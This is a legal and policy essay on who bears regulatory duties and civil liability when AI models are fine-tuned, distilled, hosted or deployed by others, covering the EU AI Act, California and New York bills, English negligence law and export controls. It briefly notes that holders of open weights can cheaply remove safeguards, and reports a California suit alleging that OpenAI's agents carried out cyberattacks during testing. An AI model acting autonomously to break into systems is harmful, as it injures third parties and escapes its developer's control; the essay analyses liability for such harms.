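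It is less clear whether Cursor's model is general-purpose, because Cursor made it narrower. "It won't help you do your taxes," Sanger said of it. Under the guidelines, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, even if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. Enough specialised training could therefore put a modifier outside the rules altogether. This probably does not apply to Cursor, because the Commission's examples of narrow models play chess or transcribe speech, whereas Composer 2 follows instructions in ordinary language, searches the web, answers questions and plans long projects.

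The Commission's interest in control of the weights also suggests that Cursor is responsible for the altered model. Moonshot says in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' training and hosting platform, under an authorised commercial partnership. But according to its own report, Cursor changed the weights itself and uploaded the new version after every training step for Fireworks' machines to fetch and run. Fireworks supplied computing during the training, and Moonshot had no control over the result.

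Cursor is therefore probably the provider of Composer 2 in Europe, assuming that it sells the model there, as a company with more than a million daily users presumably does. It would have to provide a summary of its own training data but not of Moonshot's. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, was released in May and started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) attributes 85% of the total compute to Cursor, which would be nearly six times as much as went into the original model.

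### Small changes with large effects

The one-third rule fits Cursor well because Cursor's work used a lot of compute. The main objection to the rule is that someone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute that trained it. An altered version of M that no longer refuses dangerous requests may worry regulators more than Composer 2 does, yet the person who made it would have used far less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

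Inexpensive changes can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques that improve a finished model. Most of those techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. If these results are typical, the amount of compute a modifier uses is a poor guide to how much it has changed the model.

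The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of a model's generality and capabilities, but prefers it because companies can calculate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in one number. It also argues that a modification above the one-third threshold will usually have involved a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and will have changed the risks in ways that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. These are good reasons for regulating large modifications, but they do not show that small ones are harmless. The argument about foreseeability does imply, however, that A should foresee the effects of small changes when it assesses M.

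One reply is that the one-third figure is only an indicator, and that removing safeguards could count as a significant change in systemic risk however little compute it takes. The wording of the test allows this reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's refusal to consider safeguards when it decides whether a model has systemic risk. If M is equally risky with or without its safeguards, removing them does not change its risk. Ignoring safeguards is a sensible way to judge the publisher of an open-weight model, but it leaves nobody responsible for removing them.

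The Commission also had a practical reason not to count small modifiers as providers. Williams and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 900,000, many of them apparently altered versions of others. A regulator could not supervise that many providers, and most of them will have done nothing dangerous.

### American thresholds

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made a developer responsible for every altered version of the models it covered. These were models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzes the bill as it stood that June, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less than that would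 have counted as a "derivative" of the original, as would an unaltered copy or one changed by other means.

The original developer had to take reasonable precautions to keep its model and any derivatives from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. On these numbers, B would have been a developer in its own right because it used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If B had used 2 × 10^25, its version would have been a derivative of A's model, and A would have had to consider beforehand what companies like B might do with the model.

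Closing the gap would have burdened developers of open models, who would have had to take precautions over copies they could not recall. The bill partly recognised this by requiring a shutdown capability only for copies the developer controlled. The fixed threshold also had the weakness that the Commission wanted to avoid, because it would have become a smaller share of the original compute as models grew. It was 30% for a model that only just qualified, close to the European third, but 20% for M.

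SB 53, the law that California did pass, has no separate rule for modifiers. The compute that counts towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If B has to add A's compute to its own, the total for its version of M is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP and B is a frontier developer. But on that reading, a student who fine-tunes M for an afternoon is also a frontier developer. The clause makes more sense as a way to stop developers from leaving their own later training out of the total. B then counts only its own 4 × 10^25 FLOP and has no duties. New York has largely adopted California's definitions, so the same question arises there.

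### Distilled models

Distillation, in which one company trains a new model on answers from another company's model, poses a different problem because the new model contains none of the original's weights. In Europe, if the training is large enough, the distiller is the provider of a new general-purpose model, with a provider's duties for the whole model. The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a model inherits toward that model's total, but not the compute used to train the model that supplied the answers. The distiller must still count the compute used to generate those answers, including any it discarded, unless the answers are public.

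Suppose a company distils M using a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company is an ordinary provider unless the Commission designates its model as having systemic risk. If the company had instead fine-tuned M with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and had no way to estimate M's compute, it would have been the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though the two models might behave much alike.

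New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 dropped that clause when the state adopted California's definitions, so a distiller in either state now counts only its own compute. SB 1047 would not have covered distilled models either, at least in its June version, because every derivative it listed was a copy of the original. None of these laws makes A responsible for a model that somebody distils from M, though A may be able to enforce its terms of service if the distiller was a customer.

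### When a new use is enough

The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not measure compute at all. These are systems for uses such as recruitment, education and medical devices. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises it, a company can take on the provider's duties in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
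- It makes a substantial modification to one.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company can change a system's purpose without changing its software. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and connects to it through an API. The company sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs and instructs it to return a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered any weights, but it is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.

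D could become a provider in the same way if C offers a general assistant that it has genuinely restricted to non-medical work, and the hospital uses it to recommend treatment. If C has instead presented the assistant as suitable for anything, its intended purpose includes the high-risk uses under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). C is then the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and D has not changed its purpose. According to datalawgy, excluding medical use in C's terms would not change this if C's marketing promotes such use.

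Schnurr asks whether a personnel department changes a general assistant's purpose by having it summarise and compare CVs, if staff still rank the candidates by hand. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Article 25 also depends on someone having chosen the high-risk use, but an agent that can plan and use other software may do something that counts as high-risk without anyone having chosen it.

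Substantial modification is easier to judge for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, because a high-risk system has a conformity assessment to compare it with. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements for a stated purpose, and changes foreseen in the assessment do not usually count as substantial. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants, then also uses it for internal promotions, feeds it staff performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings. If nobody assessed these changes beforehand, the retailer has probably become the provider. Retraining the tool each year on recent applications of the same kind is less likely to count, though it may change how well the tool works for different groups.

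Comparing each system with its own assessment can still miss a danger that arises from how systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one tool to score patients' risk before surgery, and other companies' tools use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company updates its tool, as its assessment allowed, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Because the other tools were set up for the old scores, the ward alarm may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it and no company has made a substantial modification.

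Altering a system also affects when these rules begin to apply to it. Mayer Brown reports that a system already in service when the rules take effect is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. If D's tool is in use before August 2028, when the rules probably start to apply to it, a later major redesign could bring it within the Act for the first time. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

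### Options for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three ways of dealing with those who modify a model: regulating them directly, requiring the original developer to guard against what they might do, and adding no new rules.

Direct regulation would let an authority act against the company that created the risk. It would also bring thousands of small firms under supervision, some of which would lack both the money to comply and enough knowledge of the original model to assess it. B, for example, has seen everything it added to M but almost nothing of what was there before.

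Putting the burden on the original developer keeps the number of regulated companies small. Developers of closed models already do much of what such a rule would require, such as monitoring customers and limiting fine-tuning. But most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes may also forbid harmless ones. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the parent to do. The EU partly prevents this by treating anyone who acts on the original provider's behalf as the original provider.

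Without new rules, governments could rely on voluntary guidance and on lawsuits after harm occurs. This places little burden on careful modifiers, but careless ones can ignore the guidance, and an injured person may struggle to prove what a modifier did to the model.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, requiring original developers to plan for modification, and watching for harm before regulating modifiers directly. If direct regulation proves necessary, they would apply it only where the original model is regulated. It would cover modifiers that knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reason to believe that their changes could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons might be a warning from the original developer, a marked gain in ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of compute. These modifiers would have to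 register and show that the altered model was still acceptably safe.

The test would probably cover B, since 4 × 10^25 FLOP is a large amount of compute and its share of M's compute would not matter. It would probably also cover someone who removed M's safeguards using little compute, whom the one-third indicator misses. But most of the test depends on what the modifier knew. A company that fine-tunes M on harmless data and never checks whether the safeguards still work has not knowingly altered them, and it may have no reason to suspect a problem. A duty to test the altered model before supplying it would cover that company, but it would also apply to many of the small firms that Williams and colleagues want to leave alone.

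## Claims for harm after a transfer

A company that breaks the EU AI Act may be fined, but the fine doesn't go to the person it hurt. D's patient, who was harmed because the hospital relied on a wrong answer, has to bring a private claim for compensation. The court will focus less on who counts as a provider than on who owed the patient a duty of care, whose product was defective and whose conduct caused the injury.

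### What contracts and licences settle

Each party in the chain has a contract or licence with the one before it, and these documents divide losses between them. The patient has agreed to none of them and has only a treatment contract with D. If C has promised B to bear all the risk of using the model, the patient can still sue B. The promise only lets B recover from C what it paid the patient.

Most published terms shift losses towards the user. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. OpenAI requires users to check output for accuracy, and GitHub makes Copilot users fully responsible for the tool's suggestions. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Replit requires users to indemnify it,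 meaning they must cover any loss their use causes the company. OpenAI indemnifies its enterprise customers against some claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features. A hospital would normally negotiate its own contract, so the consumer figures may not apply to D.

Open-weight licences give even less. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open models use, supplies the work "as is" and excludes the contributors' liability as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama licences also require anyone who uses or distributes the model to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims. If A had published M on Llama's terms and the patient sued A, A could claim the cost from B.

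Suppose instead that a court orders B to pay the patient €300,000. If C has indemnified B, C must reimburse B, and may then claim against the hospital, D, if D promised to check every answer. B could probably recover nothing from A. The loss therefore moves towards the hospital, although A and B know far more about how the model works. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers as a "squeezed middle", because their customers leave them with liability that they may be unable to pass on to their suppliers.

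### Negligence, starting with the hospital

The hospital (D) is the easiest party to sue. Under German law, a hospital's standard terms cannot exclude liability for negligently injuring a patient. The German Civil Code also presumes a treatment error when harm comes from a risk the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this to faulty equipment. It is less clear whether a hospital can fully control the risk that a language model gives a plausible wrong answer.

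There is more guidance on AI in English law, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior judges, barristers and academics, has tried to work out how existing rules apply. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which the panel published in July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but judges will probably consult it because few cases have reached them.

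In England, D might be liable even if it had not been careless. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce added a discussion of "non-delegable" duties to its final version, with the example of a National Health Service trust that uses a company's diagnostic tool. The trust has to keep its patients safe and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can claim a contribution from the developer if the developer was at fault.

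To win a negligence claim against A, B or C, the patient would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a foreseeable loss. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects developers of narrow tools to be more exposed to liability than developers of general models. The developer of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to notice. Much the same would apply to B if it had fine-tuned M for medicine, and to C if it sold a medical assistant.

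The taskforce thinks a general-purpose developer such as A is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because its model has so many possible uses. This protects A less than it seems to, since developers know that people ask general models medical questions, and a developer that advertises its model's medical test scores could hardly call medical use unforeseeable. A has a better argument that it could not foresee a hospital relying on a version that B had altered and A had never seen.

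A's conduct after release also matters. The taskforce suggests that a developer that has sent out updates to deal with risks is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. It relies on *Tulip Trading*, in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners, because they controlled the software by updating it. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage helpful updates, but expects that companies will usually be more afraid of the consequences of not updating. The argument is stronger against a developer that updates its own API, because the change reaches every customer at once, than against one that publishes a new file for others to adopt or ignore.

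### When somebody else's act comes in between

A and C could also argue that someone else caused the harm. B changed the weights, and a doctor at D accepted the answer. Neither act automatically frees A from liability, but each makes it harder to show that A's carelessness caused the injury.

Deliberate misuse is a stronger defence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks the chain of causation, so the developer is not liable. The passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives two exceptions, which cover AI that was "obviously dangerous" and anyone who could and should have stopped the misuse but did not. The second exception matters mainly for C, and for A if A sells access. If A only publishes the weights, the likelier argument against it is that the model was already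 dangerous when released.

The taskforce accepts that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger", but thinks such cases will be rare and compares a general-purpose developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since misuse of an AI model could do much more damage. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care after it sold a ship for scrap knowing that it would probably go to a dangerous yard in Bangladesh. That sale resembles open release more than selling knives does, because the broker had also given up control of the ship before anyone was hurt. But the broker knew roughly where the ship was going, whereas a developer that releases a model openly publishes it to everybody, and English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited class of people.

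The patient also has to prove what caused the wrong answer. The taskforce suggests that experts could rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards. That is easier if the weights are public than if a company has retired the model and kept the only copy. If a defendant failed to keep records, the court may draw inferences against it. English law also allows a claim against someone who materially contributed to an injury, even if no single contribution was enough to cause it. The taskforce sees no reason this rule could not apply to AI, and it would suit a case in which A's training, B's fine-tuning and a doctor's haste all played a part.

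In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the statement's expert group, lists legal questions that remain uncertain, including how the law treats general-purpose developers and highly autonomous systems, and how to prove causation when nobody can explain a model's decision. The EU considered an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but dropped it, so national law still governs those claims.

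### Defective products

Product liability lets the patient claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. English law limits it to physical goods, so it would cover a robot but probably not a chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review whether product liability should also cover software.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, and its preamble names the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The directive does not mention model weights. A developer might argue that a file of numbers is only information, which the preamble excludes, but courts will probably reject this for a file meant to run as software.

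A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. One wrong answer would not prove a defect, since nobody expects perfect answers. The patient would need evidence that the model made such mistakes more often than a hospital could reasonably expect, or that its safeguards did not work.

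The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court can order defendants to disclose evidence and presumes a defect if they refuse. It also presumes one if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

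A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on one. If C sells a medical assistant, C is its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so the patient could sue B for the model inside the assistant. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use counts as a manufacturer too. If D's technicians built the assistant on C's API, D might be liable for the product as well as for its treatment of the patient.

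The liable companies are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full sum from any one of them, which then has to recover the others' shares. They cannot exclude this liability by contract, and it is not reduced if a third party also contributed to the harm. C is in Singapore and A is in the United States, so a patient who wins in a German court may have to enforce the judgment abroad. To address this, the Directive also makes the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU liable, but a service sold over the internet may have no importer. B, in France, may be the easiest company to collect from, even if A and C are richer.

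### Modified products and open-source software

Anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. EU product-safety rules determine what counts as substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. B might therefore be a manufacturer when a patient sues, even though it stayed under the AI Act's one-third indicator.

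B could defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not change. This works well for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning may adjust most of the weights at once. B would have to show that M gave the same wrong answer before fine-tuning, which B could test because M's weights are public.

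A's position depends on whether it keeps control of M. A manufacturer keeps control of a product if it can still supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to somebody else's modification. When B fine-tunes M through A's API, A has control on both grounds. If a defect comes from an update or modification within A's control, A cannot escape liability by proving that the defect appeared after the launch.

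Open release is harder to classify because an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. If that permission counts as consent, every altered copy of M remains within A's control and A could be liable for all of them. Under the Directive's preamble, merely making it technically possible to add components does not amount to consent, which weighs against that reading. But a licence that expressly allows modification does more than make it technically possible, so a court could decide either way.

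A may not face this question, because the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, but it is commercial to charge for the software or to take users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether a company acts commercially when it publishes a model to attract customers for its paid services.

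This exclusion differs from the AI Act's open-source exemption, which M does not qualify for because it has systemic risk. Under the Directive, neither M's abilities nor its training compute affects the exclusion. The exclusion protects only A, so if C builds a free model into a commercial product, C is liable for the model's defects and cannot redirect the patient's claim to A.

### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

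American product liability can also be strict. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains that a manufacturer may be liable for an unsafe defect even if no one can identify what caused it. But courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable models as products, and its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability for disasters.

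| | Product liability bill | Catastrophic harm bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Harm caused by a defective frontier model | At least 100 deaths or 500 substantial injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| What the claimant must prove | A defect and causation | Causation, without any defect or fault |
| Who is a frontier developer | Whoever trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or develops, maintains or controls a frontier model | Whoever meets both conditions |
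| Altered models | Original developer liable unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm | All frontier developers in the chain jointly liable, including the developer of a model that somebody distilled |
| Hosts and users | Jointly liable if their conduct was a proximate cause | Exempt if independent of the developers |
| Indemnities for the developer | Void | Void if given by anyone other than a frontier developer |

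Section 4 of the product liability bill makes a frontier model a product even when a company sells it as an online service, and rules out the defence that the model acted on its own. Section 5 makes A the manufacturer of M. A could avoid liability only by proving that someone else altered M in a way that A could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as such an alteration, and neither does any modification that A should have known its release would make possible. B would also be a manufacturer because it develops a frontier model, even though it used less than 10^26 FLOP.

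Section 6 adds hosts and deployers, and its definition of deployer covers both C and D. The patient could recover full damages from any party that was a proximate cause, meaning closely enough connected to the injury to be legally responsible. That party could then seek contributions from the others, based on how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew about the model and how close it was to the injury. Under Section 7, courts are to consider the model's controls, safeguards and testing when deciding whether it was defective. The section also requires developers to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court may hold missing records against a developer.

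The product liability bill could help a German patient, because section 8 applies it to a developer that regularly does business in the state, wherever the harm occurred. A court might still decide that the case belongs in Germany. Under section 10, the bill covers any harm that occurs after it takes effect, however long ago the developer released the model.

The catastrophic harm bill would not cover harm to a single patient, but it adds up deaths and injuries over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so errors spread over many hospitals could reach the threshold. A would then be liable without proof of fault. B would not be liable unless a court added A's compute to its own, because B's own training did not use more than 10^26 FLOP. C and D would be exempt from this bill but not from other laws.

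Section 5(d) makes a developer that publishes weights strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or derived model. This is hard to reconcile with section 5(b), which already makes every frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm, with no time limit. If section 5(d) narrows that rule for open models, a company that publishes its weights faces less liability after five years than one that sells access. If it doesn't narrow the rule, it has little effect.

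The case for both bills is that developers make the decisions that determine how dangerous a model is, then use contracts to shift the losses to customers who cannot test it. Developers of open models have a serious objection. Safeguards are easy to remove and every developer knows it, so the exception for unforeseeable alterations would rarely protect anyone who publishes weights. A would be liable for harm caused by strangers it could not supervise. One reply is that A chose to publish the weights and was the last party able to prevent these uses. That is a good reason to hold A liable when somebody removes M's safeguards, but a weaker one when B fine-tunes M badly for a task that A never recommended.

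The catastrophic harm bill goes further than this reasoning supports. It counts the developer of the original model as part of the chain, even if a rival distilled that model by copying its answers in breach of the developer's terms. A could therefore be liable for a disaster caused by a model that it neither trained nor published, unless a court found its contribution too remote. The bill also has no exception for stolen weights.

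Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of AI agents unless companies had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. The same concern applies to developers. Nuclear power operators also face strict liability, but international conventions generally cap the amount and require insurance. The catastrophic harm bill has no cap or insurance requirement.

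Joint liability also creates a problem when the developer is abroad. If M had come from a laboratory in China that ignored American judgments, a hospital or host might have to pay the laboratory's share of the damages under the product liability bill.

### Who operated the technology: WhatsApp v. NSO Group

Disputes over whether a supplier is responsible for its customers' actions predate AI. The Israeli company NSO Group licensed its Pegasus spyware to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO for sending malware through WhatsApp's system to about 1,400 phones and other devices. NSO replied that its customers controlled Pegasus and were responsible for the hacking. It also claimed immunity as an agent of foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected this in 2021. Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021) reports that the judge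 called it an "easy case" because licensing the software and supporting customers did not make NSO immune.

In December 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against NSO in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024). The court found it had authority over NSO because Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. Davis Polk's *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, by WhatsApp's lawyers, explains the main holding that NSO had exceeded its authorised access to those servers and so broken the federal computer-hacking statute. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court finds Pegasus spyware maker NSO Group liable in WhatsApp hack case* reports that filings in the case showed NSO itself "installs and extracts" information, contradicting its account of its customers' role.

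A jury awarded WhatsApp $168 million in damages from NSO. The judge cut the award to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. NSO has appealed, and in June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold it in contempt, alleging that it had continued to target users.

After this ruling, a company that sells access to a model cannot rely on having merely supplied a tool if its own machines carry out an attack that a customer requested. That applies to C, and to A when it runs M itself. The comparison is limited because NSO built Pegasus to break into phones, whereas M is a general-purpose model and C may not know what a customer wants. An open-weight developer that has no part in running the model is in a much stronger position than NSO was.

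The judge also penalised NSO for making its source code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel. WhatsApp could not establish how Pegasus chose which servers to use, so the judge treated its use of servers in California as deliberate. An AI company that withholds its logs or weights in a lawsuit could face a similar finding.

People targeted with Pegasus did less well in American courts than WhatsApp. Judges dismissed suits by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean, by journalists at a Salvadoran newspaper and by Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, an Egyptian citizen, because the cases had too little connection to the places where they were filed. D's patient might have the same difficulty suing A in California, even if German courts would hear the claim.

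### General supply: Smith & Wesson v. Mexico

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that traffickers had carried across the border. A federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The act has an exception for makers that knowingly broke a law on gun sales, so Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico because its complaint did not plausibly allege that the companies had done so.

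According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, the reason is that ordinary business that incidentally helps criminals is not aiding and abetting, even if the company knows that some buyers will commit crimes. The Chamber is a business lobby and favours this outcome, but the ruling was unanimous. Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit* describes a separate opinion in which Justice Jackson objected that Mexico had not tied its claims to particular violations of law or identified the dealers who committed them. The Court did not decide whether the manufacturers were a proximate cause of Mexico's losses.

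AI companies have no equivalent federal shield, so this case would not block a negligence or product liability claim against A. But its reasoning would help A if someone accused A of aiding a crime merely by publishing M, knowing that a few downloaders would misuse it. A company that sells access can lose the benefit of that reasoning as it learns more about its customers. For example, C is no longer just supplying the public if it has seen a particular customer use the model to plan an attack and keeps serving that customer.

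### No claim to bring: Cisco v. Doe

Chinese members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and detain them. According to Partners in Justice (2026), an advocacy group, they alleged that Cisco customised the technology knowing its purpose. They sued Cisco for aiding and abetting torture and other abuses, relying on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets US federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. One of them also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

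On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), ordered the claims under the 1789 law dismissed. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue under that law, because that is a matter for Congress and such cases interfere with foreign policy. Since victims then have no right to sue the torturers under the 1789 law, they also cannot use it to sue those who helped them. The Court also held that the torture statute covers someone who "subjects" a person to torture but not someone who assists.

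The Court never decided whether Cisco was responsible for what China did with its technology. The ruling therefore protects a company that customised a system for a repressive government as much as one that sold a standard product. If A sold a foreign police force access to M, or the force downloaded M, victims abroad could not sue A under the 1789 law. The decision does not affect ordinary state-law claims, and Congress could still create a right to sue. International law determines whether a government is responsible for its use of what a company supplied.

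### When the developer runs the agents

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face in July. It involves no customer between OpenAI and those allegedly harmed. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

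OpenAI ran the tests itself, so it cannot blame a downstream modifier or host. The dispute is likely to depend on whether its precautions were adequate and whether it could have foreseen what the agents would do. The UK taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. After the attack on Hugging Face, any developer testing similar agents would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable.

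## Export controls on weights and on access

Export controls work in advance, whereas D's patient can sue only after the injury. A government requires the supplier to get permission before something dangerous leaves the country, and the conditions it sets can bind whoever holds the item afterwards. Governments have controlled weapons exports this way for decades, so they have more practice than most AI regulators at tracking an item after delivery.

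### How duties follow an item after delivery

An export licence permits a supplier to send a particular item to a particular buyer, usually for a stated use. The buyer may have to sign an end-use certificate, a statement of who will use the item and for what. For weapons, the buyer's government often signs too and promises not to pass the item to anyone else (a re-transfer) without the consent of the government that licensed the sale.

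American law on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, also binds later holders who signed no agreement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to an American item wherever it is. A German firm that sends an American machine to Turkey is re-exporting it and may need an American licence. A change of user or use within the same country can count as an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence. Anyone who resells or repairs an item knowing it was exported illegally also breaks the rules.

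An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen and not a permanent US resident, the regulations treat this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export.

The Missile Technology Control Regime applies these ideas strictly. It is an understanding among 35 governments, not a treaty, and each government applies the shared guidelines through its own law. The toughest guidelines cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which members should nearly always refuse to export. A government that approves such an export must get binding promises from the receiving government, and must itself take responsibility for ensuring that the recipient uses the item only as stated.

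Paragraph 5 of the guidelines sets out the promises, which members must also obtain for lesser items that could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. The recipient needs the supplier government's consent to change the item's use, to modify or copy it, or to pass on the item or any "replicas" or "derivatives" of it. If governments applied this to M, the US government would have a say over every copy of the weights and over B's fine-tuned version. No AI rule has yet gone that far.

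The regime exempts technology in the public domain, meaning technology that anyone can get and pass on freely. This exemption has little effect on missile controls, because companies don't publish working missile designs. But AI companies publish finished models, so the same exemption leaves out much of what regulators might want an AI rule to control.

### Category 4E091

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. It added category 4E091 to the control list for what Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) calls "certain advanced closed-weight AI models", those that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each strong open release would therefore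 have exempted some closed models as well.

M, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, was above the threshold, but A could still have published it without a licence. If A had instead sent private copies to its customers, a general exception would have covered those based in the United States and 18 allied countries, including France but not Singapore. B, a French company, could therefore have received a copy, but it would have needed a licence to send that copy on to C, a Singaporean company, even though A had complied with the rule.

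The rule also affected companies that only rented out computers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes guidance under which a cloud company could be aiding a violation if its customer exported a controlled model without a licence. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and apply for a licence if necessary. This guidance would have applied to C as a host if it had rented machines to someone training a large model.

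Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The category stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with a related provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad (noted in Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). General restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries and military uses, presumably still apply to a private copy of a model, but no category now requires a licence for weights as such.

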